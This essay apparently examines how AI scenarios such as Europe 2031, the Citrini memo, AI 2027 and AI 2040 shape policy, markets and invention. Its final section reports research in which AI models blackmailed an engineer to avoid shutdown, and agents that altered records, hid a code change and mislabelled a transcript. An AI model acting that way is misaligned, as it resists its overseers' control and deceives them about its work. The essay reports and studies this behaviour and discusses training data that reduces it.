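If people build imagined futures from material they already have, the kind of material available matters. In *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 Budapest students who were not studying science or technology, 30 in 2021–22 and 30 in 2024–25, after ChatGPT had appeared. They asked each student to imagine a very bad and a very good future with AI and robots, however unlikely, and asked separately what the student really expected.

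The students described bad futures easily and in detail, often with the help of films. When asked for a bad future, one answered, "Like the Matrix!" Of the 60 students, 50 mentioned science fiction without a prompt, although only 15 said they liked it. Another student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." Eight said science fiction hadn't influenced them, but seven of those eight had brought it up themselves.

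Good futures were much vaguer. Students hoped for better healthcare and safer countries, or for robots that would wash the dishes. Many of these futures hardly differed from the present, apart from more convenient homes. Vicsek and Pinter call this contrast an "imagination gap" and attribute it to a shortage of detailed, hopeful stories. The students' good futures are also better evidence for Jameson's view than most novels are, because the students were free to invent anything and still stayed close to the present.

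Most of the students thought that science fiction exaggerated real problems. Only two called it highly realistic, and six called it entirely unrealistic. They tended to put the films' disasters 100 to 200 years away. A few had become more positive about AI because the films seemed so unfairly negative. In the later interviews, students relied less on films and more on their own experience with AI, and talked more about misinformation and jobs.

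It is less clear that a shortage of hopeful stories caused the gap. Disasters may just be easier to describe, since a single failure can ruin a city, while a good society needs many things to go right at once. One student pointed out that a future in which everyone is happy also offers less drama. Researchers could compare the two explanations by asking a group to describe a good society after half of them have read about a detailed one, such as Iain M. Banks's Culture. The students all came from one city and one age group, so the numbers can't represent the general public.

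The gap is a problem for policy whatever its cause, because officials who can describe ten disasters and no successes will know what to prevent but not what to build. Vicsek and Pinter recommend backcasting, in which a group agrees on a future it wants and works backwards to the steps that could lead to it.

### Where a scenario comes from, and whether it is true

Critics often conclude that a scenario is wrong because it reflects present fears or interests. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, argues that talk of superintelligence is "politics masked as predictions". He observes that the loudest warnings come from people who are building the systems, and that the warnings make these people look indispensable. Even if this is correct, superintelligence could still be dangerous, because people can benefit from giving warnings that are true.

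A scenario can consist of present-day material and still be useful. Meteorologists make tomorrow's forecast entirely from measurements they already have, and it is usually quite good. Its accuracy depends on whether they have the right measurements and understand how weather changes.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, shows what a critic gains by explaining where a scenario came from. Suppose an official thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of a crippling AI cyberattack within a year, then learns that AI companies are rehearsing for one. If the companies would be 90 per cent likely to rehearse when an attack was coming, but only 30 per cent likely otherwise, the news should raise the official's estimate to:

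(0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9) = 0.25

Now suppose that Lawson is right and the companies would be 90 per cent likely to rehearse in either case, out of habit or self-interest. The calculation becomes:

(0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9) = 0.10

The rehearsals are then not evidence, and the estimate stays at 10 per cent. An official who had raised it to 25 per cent because of the rehearsals should return it to 10, but lowering it further would require evidence about cyberattacks, such as how well companies have repaired their software.

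### Turning the criticism into a test

Officials can make better use of the criticism by looking for hidden assumptions. Mechanical Dolphin's *It's not about tomorrow, 1* (2021), a blog post about scenario work, adapts Le Guin's claim for planners and recommends choosing futures that challenge people's understanding of the present. An official can do something similar with someone else's scenario by listing what it leaves unchanged, reversing one item, and checking whether the policy advice still makes sense.

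*Europe 2031*, a scenario published in June 2026 by Juijn, van Baarsen and colleagues, is a good test case because it gives definite advice. It follows Caroline, an official at the European Commission, and her friend Christian, who runs an AI company in California. The events are real up to June 2026 and invented after that. European leaders promise independence from American technology and require public bodies to buy European AI. The leading European company, Helios, stays about 18 months behind the Americans, and in 2027 the organisations that bought only European products suffer most from a wave of ransomware. Computing power runs short in 2028. In 2029 Washington rations access to its best AI, which roughly halves Europe's share. Debt and unemployment then tear the European Union apart, and in 2031 the United States demands control of ASML, the Dutch company that makes essential machines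 for producing advanced chips.

The authors say they are not making a prediction, and much of their material comes from recent history. In the story, Washington's rationing system puts countries into three tiers, as did the AI chip export rule that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and the Trump administration dropped that May. The story's debt crisis starts with doubts about French, Italian, Spanish and Greek bonds, and the narrator compares it with the aftermath of the 2008 crash. In The Parliament Magazine's *Europe’s doomsday AI scenario comes alive*, Daan Juijn says the story "plays into an existing sentiment" about Brussels.

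Pearl (2026), in *Yet Another Piece of AI-Pilled Speculative Fiction Has Gone Dangerously Viral*, objects that writers of such stories choose a terrible ending and work backwards, including only the steps that lead there. Pearl has written a book of hypothetical scenarios, so he knows the technique, but he offers no evidence that Juijn and colleagues used it. If they did, the assumptions they left unchanged would deserve particular attention, because they keep the story heading towards its chosen ending.

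Several are easy to find. The United States and China never stop racing, and the European Union keeps 27 members and its slow voting procedures. No other company learns to make ASML's most advanced machines. Helios never catches up, and computing power is scarce from 2028 on.

To reverse the last item, suppose that computing power is plentiful by 2029. In the story, American companies lose nothing when Washington limits sales to Europe, because they can sell that capacity at home. If they had capacity to spare, they would lose money from the limits and have a strong reason to fight them. Washington might still delay Europe's access to the most dangerous models for security reasons, as it does in the story starting in 2027. This change would affect the five recommendations in Europe 2031's *Summary* (2026) in very different ways.

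| Recommendation | Main argument for it | If computing power is plentiful |
|---|---|---|
| Bring tens of gigawatts of data centres to Europe | Washington wouldn't risk losing access to them | Much weaker, since Washington could do without them |
| Form a coalition with countries such as Japan and Canada | Members control scarce parts of the chip supply chain | Depends on why computing power is plentiful |
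| Make it easier to change jobs, with better support for displaced workers | Companies can adopt AI without abandoning their staff | At least as strong, since cheap AI would spread faster |
| Build on European strengths in robotics | Europe has factories and industrial data | Largely unchanged |
| Offer voters a hopeful vision of AI | People won't accept upheaval just to avoid something worse | Unchanged |

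In the second row, the answer depends on why computing power became plentiful. If factories made far more chips, they would need more of ASML's machines, and the coalition would keep much of its influence. If programmers found ways to do the same work with far fewer chips, ASML would matter less, and so would the coalition.

So the most expensive recommendation depends heavily on one assumption, while the advice on jobs, robotics and public support would hold whether or not that assumption is true. A government could begin with cheap preparations, such as faster permits and grid connections, and commit large sums to data centres only while computing power stays expensive. Juijn and colleagues would probably reply that this kind of caution ruins Europe in their story, and that a country can't build data centres quickly once a shortage begins. That is a fair reply, but it depends on how likely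 the shortage is, which is the question officials should debate.

The case against a rule to buy European depends on the race between Washington and Beijing continuing. If they agreed to slow down, as they do in *AI 2040*, Helios would have time to narrow the gap, and the rule might no longer leave hospitals with inferior defences. The case for a coalition that could mediate between the two powers would still hold, and such a coalition might help to bring about an agreement.

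Critics can apply the same method to the politics of the advice. Juijn and colleagues want to relax rules for data centres while keeping the buildings under European law. *Europe 2031 a response and call for open ended inquiry* warns that American companies and officials are already using Europe's weakness to press for deregulation. If companies accepted the faster permits and successfully lobbied against the conditions, Europe would have more data centres but less control over them than Juijn and colleagues intended. A government that follows their advice should therefore settle the conditions before it relaxes the rules.

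Making the list is the hardest part, because people tend to overlook the assumptions they share with the author, as Le Guin overlooked the problem with "he". In *Europe 2031*, AI becomes vastly more capable but remains under its owners' control throughout. Europe 2031's *About* (2026) says there is a serious chance of advanced AI going badly wrong, perhaps even causing human extinction, but that the scenario deliberately concentrates on Europe's independence. If the owners lost control, tens of gigawatts of extra computing power could add to the danger, and the coalition's most valuable work would be to demand safer models. A department making such a list should ask both a trade official, who might never include human control, and someone from an AI safety institute, who would probably put it first.

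## What happens when a scenario changes the future it describes?

*Europe 2031* found influential readers within weeks. Pearl, citing The Guardian, reports that members of the European Parliament have read it and that it has informed unofficial talks between Britain and Germany. If these readers built the data centres and Europe kept its access to the best AI, the scenario would be wrong about 2031, perhaps because people took it seriously.

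### Forecasts that cause their own success or failure

The sociologist Robert Merton's 1948 essay "The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy" describes how a false belief can come true because people act on it. A rumour spreads that a sound bank can't pay its depositors. They all rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails because no bank keeps enough cash to pay everyone at once. A forecast can also be self-defeating, meaning that people's response to it makes it false. In 1936 Merton gave the example of Karl Marx's prediction that workers would grow poorer under capitalism. Socialists who spread this message also helped to spread trade unions, which slowed the decline Marx expected.

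When a forecast can change the outcome it describes, its accuracy is a poor guide to whether the forecaster understood the situation. If one analyst says a bank will fail and another says it is safe, depositors can make either forecast come true by believing it.

A warning that people heed can later look like a mistake. In the 1990s programmers warned that computers which stored years as two digits would misread the year 2000. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, little went wrong, and many people decided that the danger had been a myth. But successful repairs would also have led to few failures, so the quiet New Year couldn't show that they were right. Countries such as Italy prepared much less and also had few serious failures, which suggests that some of the spending was unnecessary, although those countries also benefited from software that others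 had repaired.

Forecasters can sometimes allow for their own influence, as Herbert Simon showed in 1954 for election predictions. For an invented example, suppose that a major AI-related power cut has a 60 per cent chance of happening if the government does nothing and a 10 per cent chance if it acts. Suppose also that a published forecast of x gives the government a probability x of acting. The true probability of a power cut is then:

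P = 0.6(1 − x) + 0.1x = 0.6 − 0.5x

A forecaster who publishes 60 per cent reduces the real chance of the power cut to 30 per cent. The only forecast that stays correct after publication is 40 per cent, because 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4. But publishing 60 per cent lowers the chance further, so a forecaster who wants to prevent the power cut has a reason to exaggerate, and officials who suspect this have a reason to ignore the number. It would be more honest to publish both of the original figures, 60 per cent without action and 10 per cent with it. The government's decision doesn't make either figure wrong, though events can test only one of them.

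### The Citrini scenario

On Sunday 22 February 2026, the investment research firm Citrini Research published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, a fictional memo from June 2028 that may have moved share prices. In the memo, written with the investor Alap Shah, AI is as capable as its supporters hope, and this wrecks the economy. Companies start replacing office workers in early 2026. Profits rise at first, and by October the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, is close to 8,000. But people without jobs spend less, which hurts other companies and puts mortgages and private loans at risk. By June 2028 unemployment has reached 10.2 per cent and the index has fallen 38 per cent from its peak.

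Shares fell after the essay appeared, though far less than in the story. Pearl writes that the essay "caused stocks to dip". Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggests only that it may have been part of the cause. That caution is justified, because investors had already sold shares several times over the previous year out of worry about AI. The essay also came out on a Sunday, when American stock exchanges are closed, so on Monday morning traders reacted to it and the rest of the weekend's news at the same time.

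A researcher could look for stronger evidence by comparing companies named in the essay with similar companies that weren't. If the named companies' shares fell further, the essay probably had some effect. But Citrini may have chosen companies that were especially exposed to AI, and their shares would have fallen anyway.

An investor who finds a scenario absurd may still expect other people to panic, and sell before they do. A scenario can lower share prices this way, but it can't make AI better at office work. The rest of the Citrini scenario could come true only if companies replaced their staff with AI, or if share prices fell far enough to cause a recession by themselves.

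A falling share price shows only that the essay moved people, but there is better evidence that it improved some people's thinking. The asset manager Aberdeen Investments added a scenario called "AI eats all the jobs", which it adapted from Citrini to make the economics more coherent. Its analysts also stopped treating their scenarios as mutually exclusive, since more than one shock could hit within their three-year horizon. Their probabilities can therefore correctly add up to more than 100 per cent, whereas this was a mistake for the experts who imagined Canada breaking up. Clients can now see a risk that was missing before, in a form that other economists can criticise.

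Within days, the trading firm Citadel Securities published a rebuttal of the essay's reasoning, arguing that the real crisis was ignorance of basic macroeconomics, according to *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026). This kind of exchange is more useful to a finance ministry than the fall in share prices alone, because the ministry can compare two accounts of what happens to spending when companies replace workers.

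People have also turned the story into a forecast by betting on it. Octagon AI's *Will the Citrini scenario happen?* describes a prediction market that counts the scenario as having happened if at least three of five conditions are met before July 2028. The conditions include unemployment above 10 per cent and a fall of more than 30 per cent in the S&P 500. The market produces a number that anyone can check, but the number isn't quite the probability of Citrini's story, because something other than AI could cause a downturn this severe. In the financial crisis that began in 2007, American shares lost more than half their value and unemployment reached 10 per cent.

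Citrini had labelled the essay "a scenario, not a prediction", and said it wanted to prepare readers for unlikely but severe losses. But the next day, Invezz's *Citrini research* (2026) carried the headline "S&P 500 to drop 38% from 2026 highs by June 2028". According to Baseline Crypto's *Is the Global Intelligence Crisis a Crypto Opportunity?*, posts about the essay had over 22 million views on X, where many people would have seen a striking number without the opening paragraph. Pearl also told readers not to base decisions on his book of imagined disasters, but some still asked him for advice.

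Authors who expect this can put the label where people will quote it, for example by writing "imagined" beside each figure on a chart. They should also give a rough probability, because "not a prediction" could mean a 1 per cent chance or a 40 per cent chance. Anyone who writes about markets should also disclose whether they or their employers hold investments that would gain if the essay frightened readers. Citrini is an investment research firm and Shah works for an investment company. That isn't evidence of a bad motive, but readers need to know about the authors' holdings to judge any such essay.

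### Builders who take fiction as a goal

A story can also come true because an engineer likes it. Simon Lake, an American who patented a submarine in 1900, called Jules Verne "the director-general of my life" and set out to improve on the submarine in *Twenty Thousand Leagues Under the Sea*. Other accounts of fiction inspiring inventions are less reliable. Martin Cooper said in 2015 that he had gone along with the popular story that *Star Trek* inspired him to invent the mobile phone, though he didn't believe it.

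Some inventors help to make the fiction. *The Future Is Now* (Kirby, 2010) uses the term "diegetic prototype" for a technology that doesn't yet exist but works properly in a film, where characters use it as an everyday object. ("Diegetic" means belonging to the world of the story.) Kirby distinguishes these prototypes from devices that nobody expects to build, such as the vehicle that carries people to the centre of the Earth in *The Core*. The makers of a diegetic prototype want to convince audiences that the real thing would be possible, safe and worth having, and Kirby calls the results "pre-product placements".

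His main medical example is *Threshold* (1981), a film about the first permanent artificial heart. Robert Jarvik, who was developing such a heart, designed the one in the film and was one of its 11 medical advisers. The first half shows why patients need the device. A man waits for a donor heart, and then his body rejects it. Later, doctors assure a young woman that she will be the same person with a mechanical heart. The surgeon switches it on, the audience hears a faint whirr, and she walks out of the hospital without complications. In December 1982, surgeons in Utah implanted Jarvik's real heart in a patient.

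Kirby shows in detail what the advisers wanted the audience to believe, but not that the film changed anyone's mind. Jarvik's heart already existed, and researchers had tested it in animals, so the operation might well have happened without the film. Comparing the film's patient with the real one is more useful. Barney Clark, the real patient, lived for 112 days attached to a large air compressor and never went home. The heart in *Threshold* worked because it was scripted to, whereas a laboratory prototype can fail in front of its inventor. Film-makers could at least tell viewers when an adviser has a financial interest in a technology, as medical journals do with their authors.

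The leaders of technology companies openly cite fiction as a goal, and *What is the future of AI?* (Gupta, 2026) collects examples. Google's former head of search described the computer in *Star Trek* as "the ideal that we're aiming to build", and Jeff Bezos wanted Amazon's Alexa to become like it. Elon Musk told a jury that he had co-founded OpenAI to get "a Gene Roddenberry outcome", after the creator of *Star Trek*, and not a future like *The Terminator*. When OpenAI introduced a voice assistant in May 2024, its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted one word, "her", which is the title of a 2013 film about a lonely man who falls in love with his operating system.

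Such remarks are weak evidence of what caused a product, since executives choose them for an audience, and Musk made his in a lawsuit about OpenAI's purpose. They are better evidence of what the speakers find attractive, which is what worries critics. *The Science Fictional Politics of Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Finn, 2026) argues that the people leading the AI race have misread the dystopias they grew up with, because otherwise it is hard to see how *Her* could be an aspiration. The writer Alex Blechman made the same complaint in a well-known 2021 joke about a technology company that proudly announces it has built the "Torment Nexus", which a novelist had invented as a warning.

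The builders may have understood *Her* and wanted only part of it, a computer that converses naturally, without the loneliness. That still leaves the practical question of which harmful parts come with the attractive ones. In the film, the assistant talks to thousands of other people at the same time and then leaves for good, without warning users who have come to depend on it. A regulator could ask what a real company would owe its users if it withdrew an AI companion. The story can improve policy thinking in this way even if it has also encouraged the product.

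Two studies have tried to measure the effect on invention. Messeni Petruzzelli, Mora and colleagues (2024), in *Consumers’ reaction to sci-fi as a source of information for technological development*, studied the series *Black Mirror*, whose episodes mostly show technology going wrong. They compared tweets and patent applications about the technologies in each episode before and after it first appeared. The amount of Twitter discussion changed significantly in most cases, but the number of related patents filed per day changed significantly in only some.

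The changes in patents fit the idea that companies notice what viewers say, but there are other explanations. The series' writers choose subjects that people are already talking about, so inventors may be responding to the same news. Patent applications also take time to prepare, so work on some may have begun before the episodes aired. A researcher who tests 20 technologies at the usual 5 per cent threshold should also expect about one to pass by luck, even if television has no effect. Comparing each technology with similar ones that never appeared in an episode would help rule these explanations out.

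Marozzo, Crupi and colleagues (2024) ran a randomised experiment with 204 university students. Watching science fiction affected the creativity of students in science, technology, engineering and mathematics more than that of other students. This supports the idea that future builders respond to fiction more than most people do. It doesn't show whether they later build what they saw or remember the fiction's warning.

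### Can a story about a race start one?

Governments can also react to a scenario by copying its characters. Critics of race scenarios such as *AI 2027* fear that officials who read about an unstoppable contest between the United States and China will conclude that they must win it. The "missile gap" of the late 1950s is a partial precedent, though it was a mistaken estimate rather than a story. American politicians and officials warned that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles, which helped to justify building far more American ones. By 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had only a handful of long-range missiles.

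Whether a story could do this depends on what each side expects to gain. Suppose a government scores the possible results as follows, where higher is better.

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| We slow down | 10 | 0 |
| We race | 7 | 4 |

If q is the chance that the rival slows down, the expected results are:

Slow down: 10q

Race: 7q + 4(1 − q) = 4 + 3q

Slowing down is better when q is above 4/7, or about 57 per cent. A scenario that lowers the government's estimate of q from 65 to 50 per cent would therefore lead it to race. If the rival reasons in the same way, both will race, and each will soon see the other's racing as evidence that its lower estimate was right.

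The story would have no such effect if racing alone were worth 12 instead of 7. Racing would then be better at every value of q, and the government would race whatever it read about the rival. An agreement would have to change the scores, for example through inspections and penalties.

*AI 2027* could also discourage racing, because the race kills almost everyone in one of its endings. A reader who believes that two racing powers would lose control of their AI might score mutual racing at 0 instead of 4. Racing would then be worth 7q and slowing down 10q, so slowing down would be better if there was any chance that the rival would slow down too. The scenario contains a reason to race and a reason not to, and readers may accept only the first. Vice-President Vance worried about China after reading it, though he had already been worried about losing the race.

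The authors respond to such criticism by saying that describing a danger isn't recommending it. They recommended neither of their endings and offered prizes for alternative scenarios. This is a good defence of their intentions, but it doesn't show how the scenario affects readers. The claim that race scenarios cause racing is plausible but untested. Researchers could test it by randomly assigning officials to read the race without its ending, the full scenario, a scenario about an agreement, or an ordinary briefing, and then having them play a game with scores like those in the table.

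An author can easily reduce the risk by stating how likely the rival is to race and what evidence would change that estimate. Readers can then debate the estimate directly instead of absorbing it from the plot.

### How to judge a plan in story form

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a scenario that it would like to come true. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, the American and Chinese governments negotiate severe limits on AI progress and robot production, which delay superintelligence by ten years. The world economy still grows about 200-fold in the 2030s, according to the group's economic model, and a "Citizen's Dividend" shares the gains. The group calls Plan A the least bad plan it knows of.

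If governments adopt the plan and it works, the scenario will have been self-fulfilling by design. How many of its events come true depends on whether anyone follows the plan, so that count is the wrong way to judge it. It is better to ask whether the people in the story could do what it requires of them, whether they would want to, and what would happen if some of them stopped halfway.

Story form helps with the first question. A treaty proposal can call for "international cooperation" without naming anybody, but a story has to show who signs, who inspects the data centres and in what order. One reader, Csaba Tóth, praised *AI 2040* for working out such chains of events but thought it left its political assumptions unstated. In his reading, it assumes that American leaders have accepted the AI safety movement's view of the problem by 2028, and that nobody seriously considers a government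 takeover of the AI companies, although it might be legal and popular with voters.

Tóth's objection points to the main weakness of a plan in this form, which is that its authors also decide how the people who might refuse to cooperate will act. A government could correct for this by running the plan as a war game in which others make those decisions. Someone who knows Chinese politics would decide what Beijing does, and a former campaign manager could play a presidential candidate looking for a popular promise.

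The question of stopping halfway matters because slowing down alone scores 0, the worst result in the table. A plan that would be best if everyone followed it could therefore be the worst if only one side did. If inspectors could detect cheating early enough for the government to catch up, and this raised the score for slowing down alone to 3, the expected value of slowing down would become 3 + 7q. Slowing down would then beat racing when q was above 25 per cent, instead of 57, so a government could try the plan even if it thought the rival would probably cheat. Officials should therefore study the inspections in *AI 2040* more closely than its ending.

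The name "Plan A" shows that the work is a recommendation, but readers still have to work out which steps its authors consider likely and which they only hope for. If the plan gave the probability of each major decision, assuming the earlier ones had been made, readers could see where it most needs help.

### Stories that AI systems learn from

Stories may affect AI models more directly than they affect any minister. Developers train the models on enormous amounts of text, including novels about murderous computers and arguments about whether AI will betray us. If a model learns from this text how an AI usually behaves, a warning could help produce the behaviour it describes.

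Researchers at the AI company Anthropic investigated this after a 2025 test in which models from several companies, placed in a fictional scenario, sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) suggests that Anthropic's model, Claude, treated the test as the start of a dramatic story and continued it as a science fiction writer might. Its safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary conversations, which didn't prepare it to act on its own in an office. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, perhaps because its good behavior was partly tied to the name.

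To test the idea, the researchers trained a model on clearly fictional stories in which AI characters behaved well. An AI wrote the stories, and none were specifically about blackmail. They totaled 14 million tokens (short pieces of text), or roughly as many words as a hundred novels. The researchers then trained the model on ordinary conversations and compared it with a model trained without the stories. The model trained on the stories misbehaved significantly less often.

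A larger training set combined stories with documents about Claude's "constitution", Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and act. Training on it cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, but the stories account for only part of that drop. To measure their effect, the researchers added about 12,000 stories, many about an AI staying calm and setting boundaries in difficult conversations, to the other documents. Misbehaviour was between 1.3 and 3 times lower than with the documents alone. The benefits of this kind of training also persisted after later reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards.

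Some other training data reduced misbehaviour more efficiently than stories did. Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations lowered misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent, but examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons lowered it to about 3 per cent. A larger set lowered it to about 1 per cent. Conversations in which Claude advised a person facing an ethical dilemma worked as well as that larger set, with a twenty-eighth of the text. Kutasov and colleagues think a model learns more from reasons than from actions. That may also explain why stories help, since a narrator can give a character's reasons.

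Anthropic's experiments show that adding good stories improves a model's behaviour. Ars Technica (2026), in *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”*, reported them as evidence that dark fiction makes models behave badly. The experiments don't quite support that, because a remedy can work without reversing the cause of the problem. To show that dark stories do harm, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models with more and fewer of them.

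In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Cameron Tice, Puria Radmard and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, small by current standards, on text containing different amounts of discussion about AI behaving badly or well. Extra documents about badly behaved AI made the models behave noticeably worse. Extra documents about well-behaved AI cut the rate of bad choices in their tests from 45 to 9 per cent. Later training weakened these effects but didn't remove them.

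The two studies make a good case that text about AI changes how AI behaves, at least in tests. But both added large collections of deliberately written text, so they can't show that any particular novel or scenario matters. Kutasov and colleagues also used Anthropic's own models and tests, and don't know which features of the stories were necessary. Good results on blackmail tests don't guarantee good behaviour elsewhere. Anthropic reported that in later simulations, AI agents altered records, hid a change to computer code and mislabelled a transcript.

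People who write warnings about AI could try to keep them out of training data. Some researchers already add a unique string of characters to their tests so that developers can find and remove the tests. This works only if developers look for the string and other websites include it when they copy the text. Other sites carried extracts from the Citrini essay within a day or so. Writers could also stop describing how AI might go wrong, but officials would then lose the warnings, and a developer can apparently offset much of the harm with a modest amount of extra training text.

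The main duty therefore belongs to the companies that choose their models' training data. A regulator could require them to disclose whether they add or remove stories about AI, and to report how their models behave with and without the change. The companies should run those tests in settings unlike those in the stories, since a model that has learned to imitate a well-behaved character may do so only in familiar settings.
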